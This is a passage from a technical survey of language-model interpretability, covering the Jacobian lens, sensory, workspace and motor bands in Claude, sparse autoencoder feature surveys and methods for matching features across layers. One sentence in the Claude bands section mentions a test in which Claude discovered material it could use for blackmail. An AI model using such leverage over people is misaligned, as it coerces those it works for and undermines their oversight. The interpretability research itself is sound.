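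Gurnee and colleagues tested how well the lenses find intermediate steps, using six sets of prompts that require the model to compute a known concept found in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. The Jacobian lens recovered these concepts more reliably than the other lenses on all six sets, although its lead over the logit lens was modest on two. Its advantage was mainly in the earlier layers. *J-Space* shows a similar difference on the spider prompt in Gemma, where "spiders" appeared in the Jacobian lens at layer 21, several layers before "spider" appeared in the logit lens.

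Researchers can also use the method to change the model's state. Each token has a lens vector at each layer, a row of $W_U J_l$. On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Gurnee and colleagues swapped the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" vectors in Sonnet 4.5's state, and the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar two-step questions, swaps produced the answer that matched the new concept 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept worked at earlier layers than swapping the answer, as we would expect if the model computes the answer from the concept.

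The lens can also show the order of several steps. When Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens ranked the first intermediate result, 21, at the top at around 71% of the network's depth, and the next, 42, at around 79%. The answer, 49, reached the top only in the final layers.

Swaps also give some causal evidence for the English-like middle phase. When the researchers asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" in the middle layers alongside the correct Chinese answer. When they replaced these English words with "long" and "longer", the model answered with the Chinese word for "long". In this example at least, the middle layers were using something close to the English words.

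Even so, finding a word with the lens only establishes that the concept is present. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 eight passages without naming their language. The language's name appeared in the lens about as often when the model only had to continue the passage as when it had to name the language. In one Spanish passage, swapping "Spanish" for "French" made the model say that the language was French and name Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in it, but the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. A model can also use information that the lens doesn't show. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with a fixed line width, it broke the lines in about the right places, but almost no numbers appeared in the lens. Numbers did appear when the researchers asked how long a line was.

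### Three bands in Claude

Gurnee and colleagues divide Claude's layers into a sensory band, a workspace band and a motor band, with boundaries at about L38 and L92. The names come from global workspace theory, an account of conscious access in the brain, but the researchers take no position on whether Claude has experiences. They sampled 25 evenly spaced layers and renumbered them from 0 to 100, so L38 means 38% of the way through the network. The samples are about four points apart, which limits how precisely the researchers can place the boundaries.

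Gurnee and colleagues first compared the arrangement of the lens vectors at each pair of layers using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether vectors that are similar to each other at one layer are also similar at the other. By this measure, the layers fell into three blocks: roughly the first third of the network, a long middle stretch and a few layers at the end. The transition between blocks was more gradual in some models, and the researchers note that sampling only some of the layers makes it look sharper than it is.

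They then followed four other statistics from layer to layer, including next-token accuracy, persistence, and dimensionality. Next-token accuracy is how often the lens's top few tokens include the model's own top prediction. Persistence is how often the same token remains at the top of the lens at nearby positions, compared with positions in shuffled order. It is high when the lens shows a topic that lasts for several words. Dimensionality is the fraction of the residual stream's dimensions needed to account for most of the variation among the lens vectors.

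The fourth statistic, excess kurtosis, measures whether a few tokens score far above the rest. For scores $z$ with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, it is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[(z - \mu)^4]}{\sigma^4} - 3.$$

A thousand scores that follow a bell curve have an excess kurtosis of about 0. Replacing one of them with a score ten standard deviations above the mean raises the excess kurtosis to about 7.7.

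| Statistic | Sensory band | Workspace band | Motor band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token accuracy | near zero | rises slowly | rises steeply |
| Excess kurtosis | near zero | high | falls |
| Persistence | near chance | highest | falls towards chance |
| Dimensionality | low | high | rises further |

The pattern suggests that the lens reads out almost nothing that can be put into words in the first band, while it reads out lasting concepts in the second and the next token in the third.

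Gurnee and colleagues also estimated how many lens vectors a state contains. They approximated the state as a sum of lens vectors with positive weights, adding vectors until the next one improved the approximation less than a random direction would. The number of vectors was near zero in the first third of the network and levelled off at a median of about 25 in the workspace band. In that band, the selected vectors explained at most 10 percentage points more of the variation in the states than the same number of random directions did. The workspace is therefore a small part of the state at these depths.

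Twenty-five vectors represent fewer than 25 separate ideas, because related words tend to appear together. When the model read a list of unrelated words, about six of them were present somewhere in the workspace band after each new word, but only one or two were present at the single layer L79. Different layers may hold different concepts, and a record of one layer would miss most of them.

The workspace band also varies across its layers. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 sentences that implied a concept without naming it, such as a trip with croissants and the Louvre for France. They then asked it to name either the country described or a different one. Removing the "France" vector late in the band (L75 to L92) made the model less likely to say "France" in both tasks. When they removed it early in the band (L38 to L54), the model could still name the country, but it became about five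 times as likely to say "France" when asked for a different one. The late layers' representation drives the model to say the word, and the early one seems to help it avoid the word when it needs to.

The model's weights also suggest a division of labour within the band. The researchers used sparse autoencoder latents to find the directions most closely tied to a few lens vectors. Alignment with these directions was strongest early in the band for MLP neurons' input weights, which determine what they read, and late in the band for their output weights, which determine what they write. This is evidence about where the directions are used and produced rather than where they are present. Weights can only show what neurons are able to read and write, not what they do on a given input.

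The agreement between the statistics is weaker evidence than it seems, because nearly all of them depend on the same matrices $J_l$. If those matrices are uninformative in the early layers, then accuracy, kurtosis, persistence and the number of active vectors would all be low there, whatever the states contain.

### Mixing two words in the input

To test the first boundary partly without the lens, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model an artificially ambiguous word. They filled the gap in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" with a mixture of two countries' embeddings, $(1 - \alpha)\,e_B + \alpha\,e_A$. They raised $\alpha$ from 0 (purely country B) to 1 (purely country A) and recorded the state at that position at every layer. They used 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences.

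At each layer, they measured how far the state had moved along the line from its pure-B version to its pure-A version. If $h(\alpha)$ is the state for a given mixture, this amounts to

$$s(\alpha) = \frac{(h(\alpha) - h(0)) \cdot (h(1) - h(0))}{\|h(1) - h(0)\|^2},$$

which is 0 for pure B and 1 for pure A. In the early layers, $s$ rose roughly in proportion to $\alpha$. From about L38 onwards it stayed near 0, switched abruptly at some value of $\alpha$, and then stayed near 1. By the middle of the workspace band, even the most ambiguous mixtures usually produced a state close to one country or the other, and few ended up in between.

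Since $s$ doesn't involve $J_l$, this is evidence that the model itself changes at around this depth. But the change was gradual. Gurnee and colleagues measured the increase in $\alpha$ needed for $s$ to go from 0.1 to 0.9, a width that would be 0.8 if $s$ were exactly proportional to $\alpha$. This width fell steeply between about L21 and L42, so much of the sharpening took place before the proposed boundary. An abrupt switch might also build up over many layers, each pushing an in-between state slightly towards one side, without any particular layer marking the start of a workspace.

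The same experiment showed that even the lens can detect some content in the first band. When the input was a single country's embedding, the lens showed that country's name within a few layers. With the most ambiguous mixtures, it showed one of the two names only by L38.

Gurnee and colleagues say they don't know whether the early layers really lack content that the model could put into words, or whether the lens fails to read it. The lens might fail there because it relates each layer to the final one, and the early layers are furthest from the final layer. They also say they chose the late boundary after looking at the statistics, without a principled definition of what separates workspace from motor representations. At any depth, the lens may miss concepts that don't have a single-token name. For example, in a test where Claude discovered material it could use for blackmail, the lens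 showed only the fragment "black".

### What averaging favours

Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, examined what the averaging does. An average of many matrices needn't resemble any of them, and in four open models they found that the averaged Jacobian did look quite different from the individual ones. They then worked out which directions survive. For a direction $v$ of length 1, the length of the lens's output is a product of three factors:

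$$\|J_l v\| = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v)$$

The first factor, $a(v)$, is the average size of the change in the final state when we nudge the earlier state along $v$. The lag coherence $\rho_\tau(v)$ is 1 if the change has the same direction at all later positions, and lower if the direction varies between positions. The context coherence $\rho_c(v)$ is 1 if the change has the same direction in all contexts, and lower if the direction varies between contexts.

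For example, if a nudge along one direction always changes the final state by 2 units in the same way, both coherences are 1 and the lens gives that direction a length of 2. A nudge along another direction might change the final state by 5 units, but one way in half of all contexts and the exact opposite way in the other half. The context coherence is then 0, so the lens gives this second direction a length of 0, even though it has the larger effect in every context.

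The lens should therefore favour features like a document's topic, which affects many later tokens in much the same way, over features like word type, which changes from token to token. Ostrow and colleagues say this accounts for several of the original findings without settling whether there is a workspace. A lens with these preferences would pick out long-lasting concepts in the middle band. Ostrow and colleagues also prove that a direction the lens favours can explain almost any share of the variation in the states. The low figure of 10% is therefore compatible with the theory, but it isn't evidence that the model keeps a separate set of important directions.

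The theory also gives a reason to be careful when comparing layers. How much a nudge grows depends on how many layers remain, so the lens can select more strongly by growth at early layers than near the output, where $J_l$ approaches the identity. With more layers remaining, the context can also change a direction's effect in more places, which could lower the context coherence. If so, the lens might return little from an early layer simply because the model later uses its features in many different ways.

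*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) found that the average also combines two kinds of effect. The largest Jacobians connected a position either to itself or to a few particular positions. The paper proposes masking some pairs of positions to separate a readout of the immediate prediction from one of longer-lasting concepts. If the balance between these effects changes with depth, averaging them together could explain some of the difference between the workspace and motor bands.

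The lens may also behave differently in other architectures. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) applies it to transformers that run the same layers repeatedly. The paper argues that the lens's failures can reveal something about the architecture, because the lens comes from the model's own computation. If so, the poor readouts in Claude's early layers might also be informative, although they don't show which explanation is right.

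Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, computed Jacobian lenses for 45 open-weight models, including 23 language models from five families. They measured how similarly models from different families arrange the lens vectors for the same 1,456 words. The CKA score, where 1 means the same arrangement, rose steadily from 0.50 at the first layer to 0.78 at 87% of the depth. At the first layer, the lens vectors agreed less than the models' unembedding vectors, which scored 0.64. Different families may process words differently in their early layers, or the average may be less reliable there. The rise shows no obvious step a third of the way through, but agreement between models doesn't have to follow the boundaries within each one.

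## What kinds of features each layer holds

Feature surveys are meant to give a more complete inventory of each layer than probes or lenses can. Researchers train a sparse autoencoder on each layer's activations, label its latents by type, and plot the number of each type against depth. If most latents in the first layers represented single words and most in the middle layers represented topics, the two groups of layers would probably be doing different work.

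The meaning of the counts depends on which activations the dictionary reconstructs. A dictionary for the residual stream lists features present at a layer, while a dictionary for an MLP's output lists features the MLP produces. Neither dictionary shows whether later layers use those features.

### Surveys of neurons

Before sparse autoencoders became common, researchers ran surveys of this kind on neurons. In 2021 Geva and colleagues sampled MLP neurons from every layer of a 16-layer language model. They collected the passages that activated each neuron most strongly and had annotators describe what those passages shared. The annotators mostly found shallow patterns in the lower layers, such as passages ending in the same word. Semantic patterns, such as passages on the same subject, were more common in the upper layers.

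Researchers can also classify a neuron by its effect on the output. If $w$ is the direction the neuron writes to the residual stream, then $z = W_U w$ gives one number per token, the amount by which the neuron directly raises or lowers that token's score. In 2024 Gurnee and several co-authors used the distribution of these numbers to define prediction neurons and suppression neurons in GPT-2 models. Both have high kurtosis, so they affect a few tokens far more than the rest. They differ in skew:

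$$\text{skew} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(z - \mu)^3]}{\sigma^3}$$

A prediction neuron raises the scores of a few tokens, which gives it positive skew, while a suppression neuron lowers the scores of a few tokens and has negative skew. For example, if a thousand scores follow a bell curve except for one that is ten standard deviations above the mean, their skew is about 0.8. Moving that score to ten standard deviations below the mean changes the skew to about −0.8 but leaves the kurtosis the same.

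Prediction neurons became more common after the middle of the network, and suppression neurons became much more common in the last few layers. Later work used counts like these to help divide networks into stages.

Like the logit lens, this definition misses anything that later layers still have to convert into a prediction, which may partly explain the scarcity of prediction neurons in early layers. Many neurons are also polysemantic, so a survey that gives each neuron one label will often describe only one of the things that neuron responds to.

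### Dictionaries for every layer

Dictionaries are meant to solve the second problem, but training them takes far more computation than training probes. For *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum and colleagues used over 20% as much computation as it took to train GPT-3. Most surveys therefore rely on published suites of dictionaries. He, Shu and colleagues (2024) released *Llama Scope*, with 256 dictionaries for the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released *Gemma Scope 2*, which covers five sizes of Gemma 3.

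| Suite | Models covered at every layer | Latents per dictionary | What controls sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B | 16K, 65K | a price for each active latent |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 9B | 16K, 131K | a price for each active latent |
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | 32K, 128K | a variant of TopK, which keeps the K largest latents |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | 16K, 256K | a penalty for missing a target of 10 or 100 active latents |

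The training method largely determines the average number of active latents per token, so this number doesn't reliably measure how much is going on at a layer. A plain TopK dictionary has at most K active latents on every token, whatever the layer. Training toward a target number, as in Gemma Scope 2, has a similar effect. The number can vary more freely when training applies a fixed penalty for each active latent, as in the first Gemma Scope.

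If the number of active latents is fixed, differences between layers appear in the reconstruction error instead. Researchers often report it as the fraction of variance unexplained,

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \bar{x}\|^2},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation. A perfect dictionary scores 0, and one that always returns the average scores 1. In *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2025) say that reconstruction becomes harder at deeper layers, and suggest that the features there are more abstract and more entangled. A simpler possibility is that more features are active at once than the dictionary is allowed to use.

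Some latents never activate on any text. They add to the size of the dictionary without representing anything, so researchers need to exclude them before calculating what share of latents is of each type.

Explanation scores measure whether a short description of a latent predicts when it fires. McDougall and colleagues show a language model some sequences on which a latent fires and some on which it doesn't, and ask it to describe the latent. They then ask the model to sort a new, shuffled list of sequences using that description. In dictionaries for four layers of Gemma 3 1B, latents that fired rarely scored slightly higher than those that fired often.

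Explanation scores can't establish that a layer has learned anything. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that networks with random weights can score as well as trained ones. A layer may score highly only because its activations are easy to describe in terms of the input.

### The tokens a latent reads and writes

Explanations of this kind rely on the text that activates a latent. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) classified latents from the weights alone. They used Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B and 9B and Llama Scope dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B, all trained on the residual stream.

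Each latent has two directions. The encoder direction $r_i$ determines which states activate the latent, and the decoder direction $d_i$ is what the latent adds to the reconstruction. Liu and Deng compared the first with the embedding of every token and the second with the unembedding:

$$\text{input scores} = W_E\, r_i \qquad\qquad \text{output scores} = W_U\,\text{Norm}(d_i)$$

A latent's input scores are high for tokens that tend to activate it, and its output scores are high for tokens that it directly makes more likely. For one latent at layer 27 of Gemma 2 9B, the top output tokens included "freezer", "ice" and "cold".

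Liu and Deng call a latent semantic if it passes three tests. Its top ten tokens must be spelled similarly and have similar embeddings, and the scores of its top 100 tokens must have low entropy, meaning that a few tokens score much higher than the rest. "Token-aligned" is a better description of these latents, because a latent for sarcasm would fail the tests, while a latent for one word and its variants, which Geva and colleagues would have called shallow, would pass.

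In both Gemma models, the share of token-aligned latents was high in the first layers, fell towards the middle and rose again near the end. The share averaged 24% in the 2B model and 26% in the 9B model when measured by output scores. Input scores gave a similar curve.

In Llama, the share of latents closely tied to a particular token, as measured by output scores, was near zero in the first layers and rose to over 50% in the last. The share measured by input scores was very high in the first layers and negligible after the first third of the network. The two shares crossed at layer 11, where both were below 1%.

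Liu and Deng attribute the difference to tied embeddings. Gemma 2 uses the same vector to read a token and to predict it, so $W_E = W_U$, while Llama 3.1 8B learns separate vectors. Suppose the embedding of "cat" is (1, 0), and an early latent detects the word by reading that direction and writes the same direction back. With tied embeddings, the unembedding vector for "cat" is also (1, 0), so the latent has an input score and an output score of 1 for the word. If the unembedding vector is (0, 1) instead, the output score is 0, and only the input score shows what the latent does.

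The left side of Gemma's U may therefore consist largely of latents that recognise input tokens, and the right side of latents that predict output tokens. In Llama the same two groups would appear as separate curves. A latent's two directions are similar in Gemma, as this explanation requires. Their average cosine similarity is about 0.8 at most layers of the 9B model, but about 0.55 in the early ones. In Llama it is much lower throughout. But the comparison includes only one model with untied embeddings, and that model's dictionaries also come from another research group and differ in width and training method. Any of these could contribute to the difference.

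Liu and Deng used ablation to test the output scores. They took up to 100 token-aligned latents per layer and ran the model on the text that activated each one most strongly. At the position where activation peaked, they set the latent to zero and measured how much the score of its top output token changed. For comparison, they removed a latent that failed all three tests but fired at the same position and had a decoder direction of almost the same length. The table gives the median change, ignoring its sign, at some of the layers they tested.

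| Model | Layer | Token-aligned latent removed | Comparison latent removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 5 | 1.36 | 0.04 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 20 | 0.82 | 0.04 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 40 | 7.13 | 0.03 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 | 1.21 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30 | 4.64 | 0.09 |

At every layer tested, the token-aligned latent had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs. Even Gemma's early latents influence the token they are aligned with, so the left side of the U isn't just an artifact of the arithmetic. The gap is probably exaggerated, though. Liu and Deng matched the lengths of the decoder directions but not how strongly the latents fired, and they tested each token-aligned latent at its peak. They also measured the change on that latent's own top token, which the comparison latent wouldn't be expected to affect in particular. The ablations didn't test the input scores, because removing a latent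 can't show what it reads.

### Latents that direct attention

Many latents have no clear connection to a token, especially in the middle layers. Some may influence where the next layer's attention heads look. Liu and Deng passed each decoder direction through a head's query and key weights to get a query vector $q_i$ and a key vector $k_i$ for every latent. The score between latents $i$ and $j$ is then

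$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}},$$

where $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of these vectors. A high score means that a position where latent $i$ is active will tend to attend to a position where latent $j$ is active.

To track attention across layers, Liu and Deng averaged each latent's scores over all keys and added up the results for each head. In Gemma, the totals were negative in the early and late layers and strongly positive in the middle. In Llama, they were negative almost everywhere, but their magnitude also peaked in the middle. Liu and Deng argue that the negative sign doesn't matter, because a softmax depends only on the differences between scores. For example, scores of 1, 2 and 3 produce the same attention weights as −9, −8 and −7.

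That argument also weakens the evidence from the peak. Subtracting the average over keys from the scores doesn't change the softmax's output, so a large average doesn't mean that the latent changes where a head attends.

Their analysis after the softmax avoids this problem. They called a latent a query specialist if, in at least one head, it gave more than 95% of its attention to ten keys. They called a latent a key hub if the ten queries that attended to it most gave it more than 25% of their attention on average. Both kinds appeared at every depth. In Gemma, their numbers rose and fell with a period of two layers, which matches the model's alternation between layers that attend to nearby tokens and layers that attend to the whole text. Llama, whose layers don't alternate this way, showed no such pattern.

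Removing a query specialist changed its head's attention far more than removing a comparison latent did, by a median factor of 43 to 2,161 depending on the layer. For key hubs, the factor was 9 to 37. These comparisons also did not match the latents for activation strength, but the factors are so large that many of these latents probably direct attention.

In Gemma and the later part of Llama, token-aligned latents tended to have lower attention scores than other latents, although the two groups overlapped a great deal. In Llama's early layers, however, latents that recognised input tokens could have higher attention scores than the rest. Liu and Deng suggest that preparing incoming tokens for the rest of the network depends heavily on attention.

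### Languages and speech

Other surveys count latents for one kind of content. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) looked for latents that respond to a single language in Llama 3.2 1B. Their dictionaries covered every layer's MLP outputs and had about two million latents in total. They measured how often each latent fired in 15 languages. They counted a latent as language-specific if it fired on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of the examples in one language, and less than half as often in every other language.

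Only 540 latents, about one in 4,000, qualified as language-specific, and most were in the middle to late layers. Latents shared by two to eight languages had a similar distribution, but those shared by nine or more were concentrated in the early to middle layers. Gemma 2 showed a similar trend for language-specific latents. Suppressing language-specific latents made the model worse at predicting text in their language and had relatively little effect on other languages, so the model does use them.

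Andrylie and colleagues see this as support for a sequence much like Wendler and colleagues' three phases, with language-independent meanings in the middle. The evidence is better for the end of the sequence than for the start. The first layers might also have many language-specific latents, since the input is in a particular language, but the survey would miss some of them. For example, it would leave out a latent for a single German word, because that latent would fire on far fewer than 10% of German tokens.

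The profile is different in a text-to-speech model. *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders* (Koriagin, Aparin and colleagues, 2026) studies CosyVoice3, which uses a small Qwen language model to turn text into a sequence of speech tokens. The paper classes a latent as audio if at least 80% of the 20 positions that activate it most strongly are speech tokens, as text if at most 20% are, and as mixed otherwise.

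| Layer | Text | Audio | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 45% | 43% |
| 20 | 22% | 74% | 4% |
| 23 (final) | 83% | 14% | 3% |

Mixed latents reached their highest share, 47%, at layer 12. Koriagin and colleagues think the middle layers combine text and speech, and layers 16 to 20 determine the sound. They suggest that the final layer moves the state back into coordinates close to the text vocabulary before the output.

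This last step is doubtful, since the model's output is speech. The sequences recorded at the final layer were much shorter than those at other layers, and a larger share of their positions were text. A sample with more text would produce more text latents even if the model's features had stayed the same. The change in the sample could also have contributed to the rise in explained variance (1 − FVU) from 0.82 at layer 20 to 0.945 at layer 23.

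### Why raw counts mislead

A wider dictionary often splits one latent into several specialised ones. For the same model, a narrow dictionary might have one latent for numbers and a wide one might have ten, for dates, prices and so on. If features split more readily at some depths than at others, changing the width will change the shape of the profile across layers as well as its height.

Dictionary width also complicates comparisons between models. On average, 54% of latents were query specialists in Gemma 2 9B but only 10% in Llama, whose dictionaries were twice as wide. Liu and Deng note that the same number of specialists would be a smaller percentage of a larger dictionary. But Llama also had fewer specialists, roughly 3,200 per layer compared with 8,800 in Gemma, so that can't be the whole explanation. They add that if two latents share the work of one, each may score too low to pass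 the threshold. Their method also makes every latent compete with the whole dictionary for attention, whereas only a few hundred might be active in a real text.

The number of active latents also affects interpretability scores. In Llama 3.2 1B, Shi and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the interpretability of latents from 1 to 5. The average for TopK dictionaries fell from over 4.0 with 48 active latents per token to about 3.7 with 72. Two layers compared at different levels of sparsity could therefore differ by this much even if their features were equally easy to interpret.

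Activations also differ in length between layers, by several orders of magnitude in Gemma 2. With a fixed penalty $\lambda$ for each active latent, using a latent lowers the training loss only if it reduces the squared error by more than $\lambda$. Suppose a latent accounts for 2% of an activation's squared length. If that squared length is 100 at an early layer and 10,000 at a late one, the latent reduces the error by 2 at the early layer and by 200 at the late one, so with $\lambda = 10$ using it would lower the loss only at the late layer. Lieberum and colleagues therefore rescale the activations of every layer to the same average squared length before training.

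A latent's label depends on the method used to assign it. Andrylie and colleagues used statistics to identify two latents at layer 15 as specific to English. A language model given texts that activate them described one as responding to conversational and narrative fragments and the other to structural elements of formal writing. A survey based on those descriptions would not have counted either as an English latent. The training text also affects which latents a dictionary contains. The Gemma Scope dictionaries were trained mainly on English, and their reconstructions did the most damage on a multilingual collection of parliamentary debates, so they may lack latents for other languages.

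Average explanation scores also depend on the mix of latents. At layer 20 of the speech model, an evaluator using the descriptions picked out matching examples with an AUROC of 0.92 for text latents, 0.65 for audio latents and 0.56 for mixed ones. If these scores were the same at every layer, the average would still rise from 0.71 at layer 20 to 0.87 at the final layer, only because the final layer has more text latents.

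Finally, the number of interpretable features found can depend on the activation threshold. Shi and colleagues kept only contexts in which a latent's activation exceeded 15. With that threshold, TopK dictionaries had more than 3,000 interpretable latents and a crosscoder had about 200. The researchers suspect that the right threshold for the crosscoder is lower. A threshold that suits one layer could likewise be wrong for another.

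Liu and Deng set each threshold at the median of a single layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network for output scores and near the start for input scores, and applied it to all the other layers. The height of their curves therefore depends largely on this convention. When they moved the thresholds from the 25th to the 75th percentile, the average share of token-aligned latents in Gemma 2 9B by output scores fell from 50.5% to 10.0%. The order of the layers by output scores barely changed, and its rank correlation with the original curve was at least 0.95 in all three models. For input scores, the correlation fell as low as 0.72.

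The entropy test was also much weaker for input scores. A hundred equally likely tokens have an entropy of ln 100 ≈ 4.6052, and the cut-off for Gemma 2 9B was 4.6050, so a latent could pass with almost even scores. Because Liu and Deng didn't normalise the encoder directions, a longer vector pointing the same way would spread the scores further apart and lower the entropy. Part of the variation in the input curves could therefore come from the lengths of the encoder vectors.

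## Following a feature from layer to layer

The dictionaries used in feature surveys number their latents arbitrarily, so latent 500 at layer 10 usually has nothing to do with latent 500 at layer 11. A feature's direction may also change with depth, so dictionaries at different layers can represent the same feature differently. If a latent seems to have no counterpart at the next layer, the model may have dropped the feature, or that layer's dictionary may have failed to learn it.

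### Three tests of sameness

Researchers have three kinds of test for whether latents at different layers represent the same feature. They can compare decoder directions by cosine similarity, which requires only the dictionaries' weights. They can run text through the model and check whether the latents fire on the same tokens. They can also intervene on the latents to see whether they have similar effects on the output, or whether removing the earlier one changes the later one.

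These tests can disagree. If layer 6 rotates a feature for Paris from (1, 0) to (0, 1), the latents before and after that layer fire on the same tokens, but their cosine similarity is 0. A latent for the word "evidence" and a later one for evidence in court may have similar directions but fire together only in some contexts. A latent for spiders may strongly affect a later one for the number eight, although they represent different things.

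In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) measured how often directional similarity and causal effects disagree. They trained dictionaries on Pythia 160M's residual stream after layer 7, on the output of layer 8's MLP, and on the stream after layer 8. They looked for triples in which an earlier stream latent and an MLP latent together predicted a later stream latent (the target) better than either did alone. They tested a triple by subtracting the MLP latent's contribution and measuring the change in the target.

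In 38,125 triples, the target changed by at least two of its standard deviations. In 88.0% of these, neither the earlier stream latent nor the MLP latent had a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more with the target. Even a threshold of 0.4 would have missed 62.1% of them. But when the MLP latent did reach 0.7, removing it had a strong effect in 70.2% of triples. So high cosine similarity is a fairly good sign of a causal link, but many causal links exist without it.

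One reason is that a latent's encoder direction determines what activates it. If the MLP latent has activation $a$ and decoder direction $d_u$, and the target has encoder direction $r_t$, then removing the MLP latent changes the target's score before the activation function by

$$-a\,(r_t \cdot d_u).$$

The cosine test compares $d_u$ with the target's decoder direction $d_t$ instead. If $d_t$ is (1, 0), $r_t$ is (1, −1) and $d_u$ is (0, 1), the cosine similarity is 0, but removing the MLP latent raises the target's score by $a$.

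The 88% figure probably overstates the disagreement. The same MLP latent and target can appear together in many triples, each with a different stream latent. The threshold for a strong effect is also low for latents that seldom fire. If a latent fires at strength 10 on 1% of tokens and is zero on the rest, its standard deviation over all tokens is about 1, so a drop of 2, a fifth of its activation, is enough. In Gemma 3 4B, where Droste and colleagues tested only the 30,000 highest-ranked triples, the figure was 53.6%.

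### Matching latents by their weights

SAE Match, which Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024) introduced in *Mechanistic Permutability*, pairs every latent at one layer with exactly one at another. For decoder directions $d_i^A$ and $d_j^B$, it finds the one-to-one assignment $\pi$ that minimises

$$\sum_i \|d_i^A - d_{\pi(i)}^B\|^2.$$

The lengths of the vectors add the same amount to this sum whatever the assignment, so minimising it is equivalent to maximising the total of the dot products. Standard algorithms can find the best assignment without running any text through the model. (The full method also compares encoder weights, but decoder weights alone worked about as well.)

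Before matching, the method corrects for scale. Activations in Gemma 2 grow with depth, and so do the thresholds above which latents in a JumpReLU dictionary fire. The decoder directions have similar lengths at every layer, so they don't reflect this growth. Balagansky and colleagues fold each threshold $\theta$ into the weights by multiplying the latent's decoder direction by $\theta$, dividing its encoder weights and bias by $\theta$, and setting the threshold to 1. This lets the matching account for the growth without changing the reconstruction. For example, a latent with direction (1, 0), threshold 5 and activation 8 contributes (8, 0) to the reconstruction. After folding, its direction is (5, 0) and its activation is 1.6, so it still contributes (8, 0).

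To check the matches in Gemma 2 2B, the researchers asked a language model to compare published descriptions of the paired latents. Almost no pairs in the early layers had the same meaning, but more did after layer 10. When the researchers followed latents from layers 10, 12 and 20, the similarity in meaning declined gradually and remained substantial for about five layers.

The poor matches in early layers may be partly due to the choice of dictionaries. Those for layers 0 to 4 averaged between 59 and 141 active latents per token, compared with 68 to 83 for layers 5 to 24. When Balagansky and colleagues chose dictionaries with more similar numbers of active latents across layers, their matches reconstructed the next layer's state considerably better.

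They also tried skipping a layer by encoding the state before it, moving each activation to the matching latent, and decoding the result with the next layer's dictionary. Beyond layer 10, this did little damage to the model's predictions. But the matching doesn't explain much of this result, because passing on the previous layer's reconstruction without any matching worked at least as well.

One-to-one matching also pairs latents that have no real counterpart, and it can't represent a feature that splits or merges. Suppose latent A1 has a similarity of 0.9 with B1 and 0.8 with B2, while A2 has 0.85 with B1 and 0.1 with B2. The assignment with the highest total similarity, 1.65, pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, even though B1 is the closest match for both.

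Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, dropped the one-to-one rule and looked for each latent's origins within its layer. They compared each latent in the residual stream after a layer with those in the stream before the layer, the attention output and the MLP output, and found the most similar decoder direction in each. A close match only in the earlier stream suggests that the layer passed the feature on. A close match only in the attention or MLP output suggests a new feature, and close matches in both the earlier stream and one of these outputs suggest that the layer processed an existing feature. Linking these matches across many layers gives a flow graph.

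To see how origins change with depth in Gemma 2 2B, Laptev and colleagues recorded which of a latent's closest matches were active whenever it fired. In layers 0 to 5, many latents had no active match. The proportions were fairly stable from layer 6 to layer 15. From layer 16 onwards, latents with an active match only in the earlier stream became more common, and after layer 18, those with an active match only in the MLP output became rarer. The researchers infer that the late layers create fewer new features.

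Interventions partly support the matches. Removing a latent's most similar predecessor switched the latent off far more often than removing one picked at random from its five most similar predecessors. Suppressing the latents in a flow graph at several layers was also better at keeping a scientific theme out of generated text than suppressing only those the graph started from.

### Latents that fire together

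Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, instead compared when latents fire. They used published dictionaries for the 12 layers of GPT-2 small, each with 24,576 latents, and recorded activations on 10 million tokens. For every pair of latents in neighbouring layers they calculated the correlation of their activations and three measures of overlap:

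| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | share of the later latent's firings on which the earlier one also fires | 40/40 = 1 |
| Sufficiency | share of the earlier latent's firings on which the later one also fires | 40/100 = 0.4 |
| Jaccard similarity | tokens on which both fire, divided by tokens on which at least one does | 40/100 = 0.4 |

In the example, the earlier latent fires on 100 tokens and the later one on 40 of those. We would expect this pattern if a general feature becomes more specialised. The post *Analyzing how SAE features evolve across a forward pass*, by the same team, describes a latent at layer 2 that responds to "evidence" in many contexts. Its successors respond to the word in separate contexts. One at layer 4, for example, responds to evidence in court.

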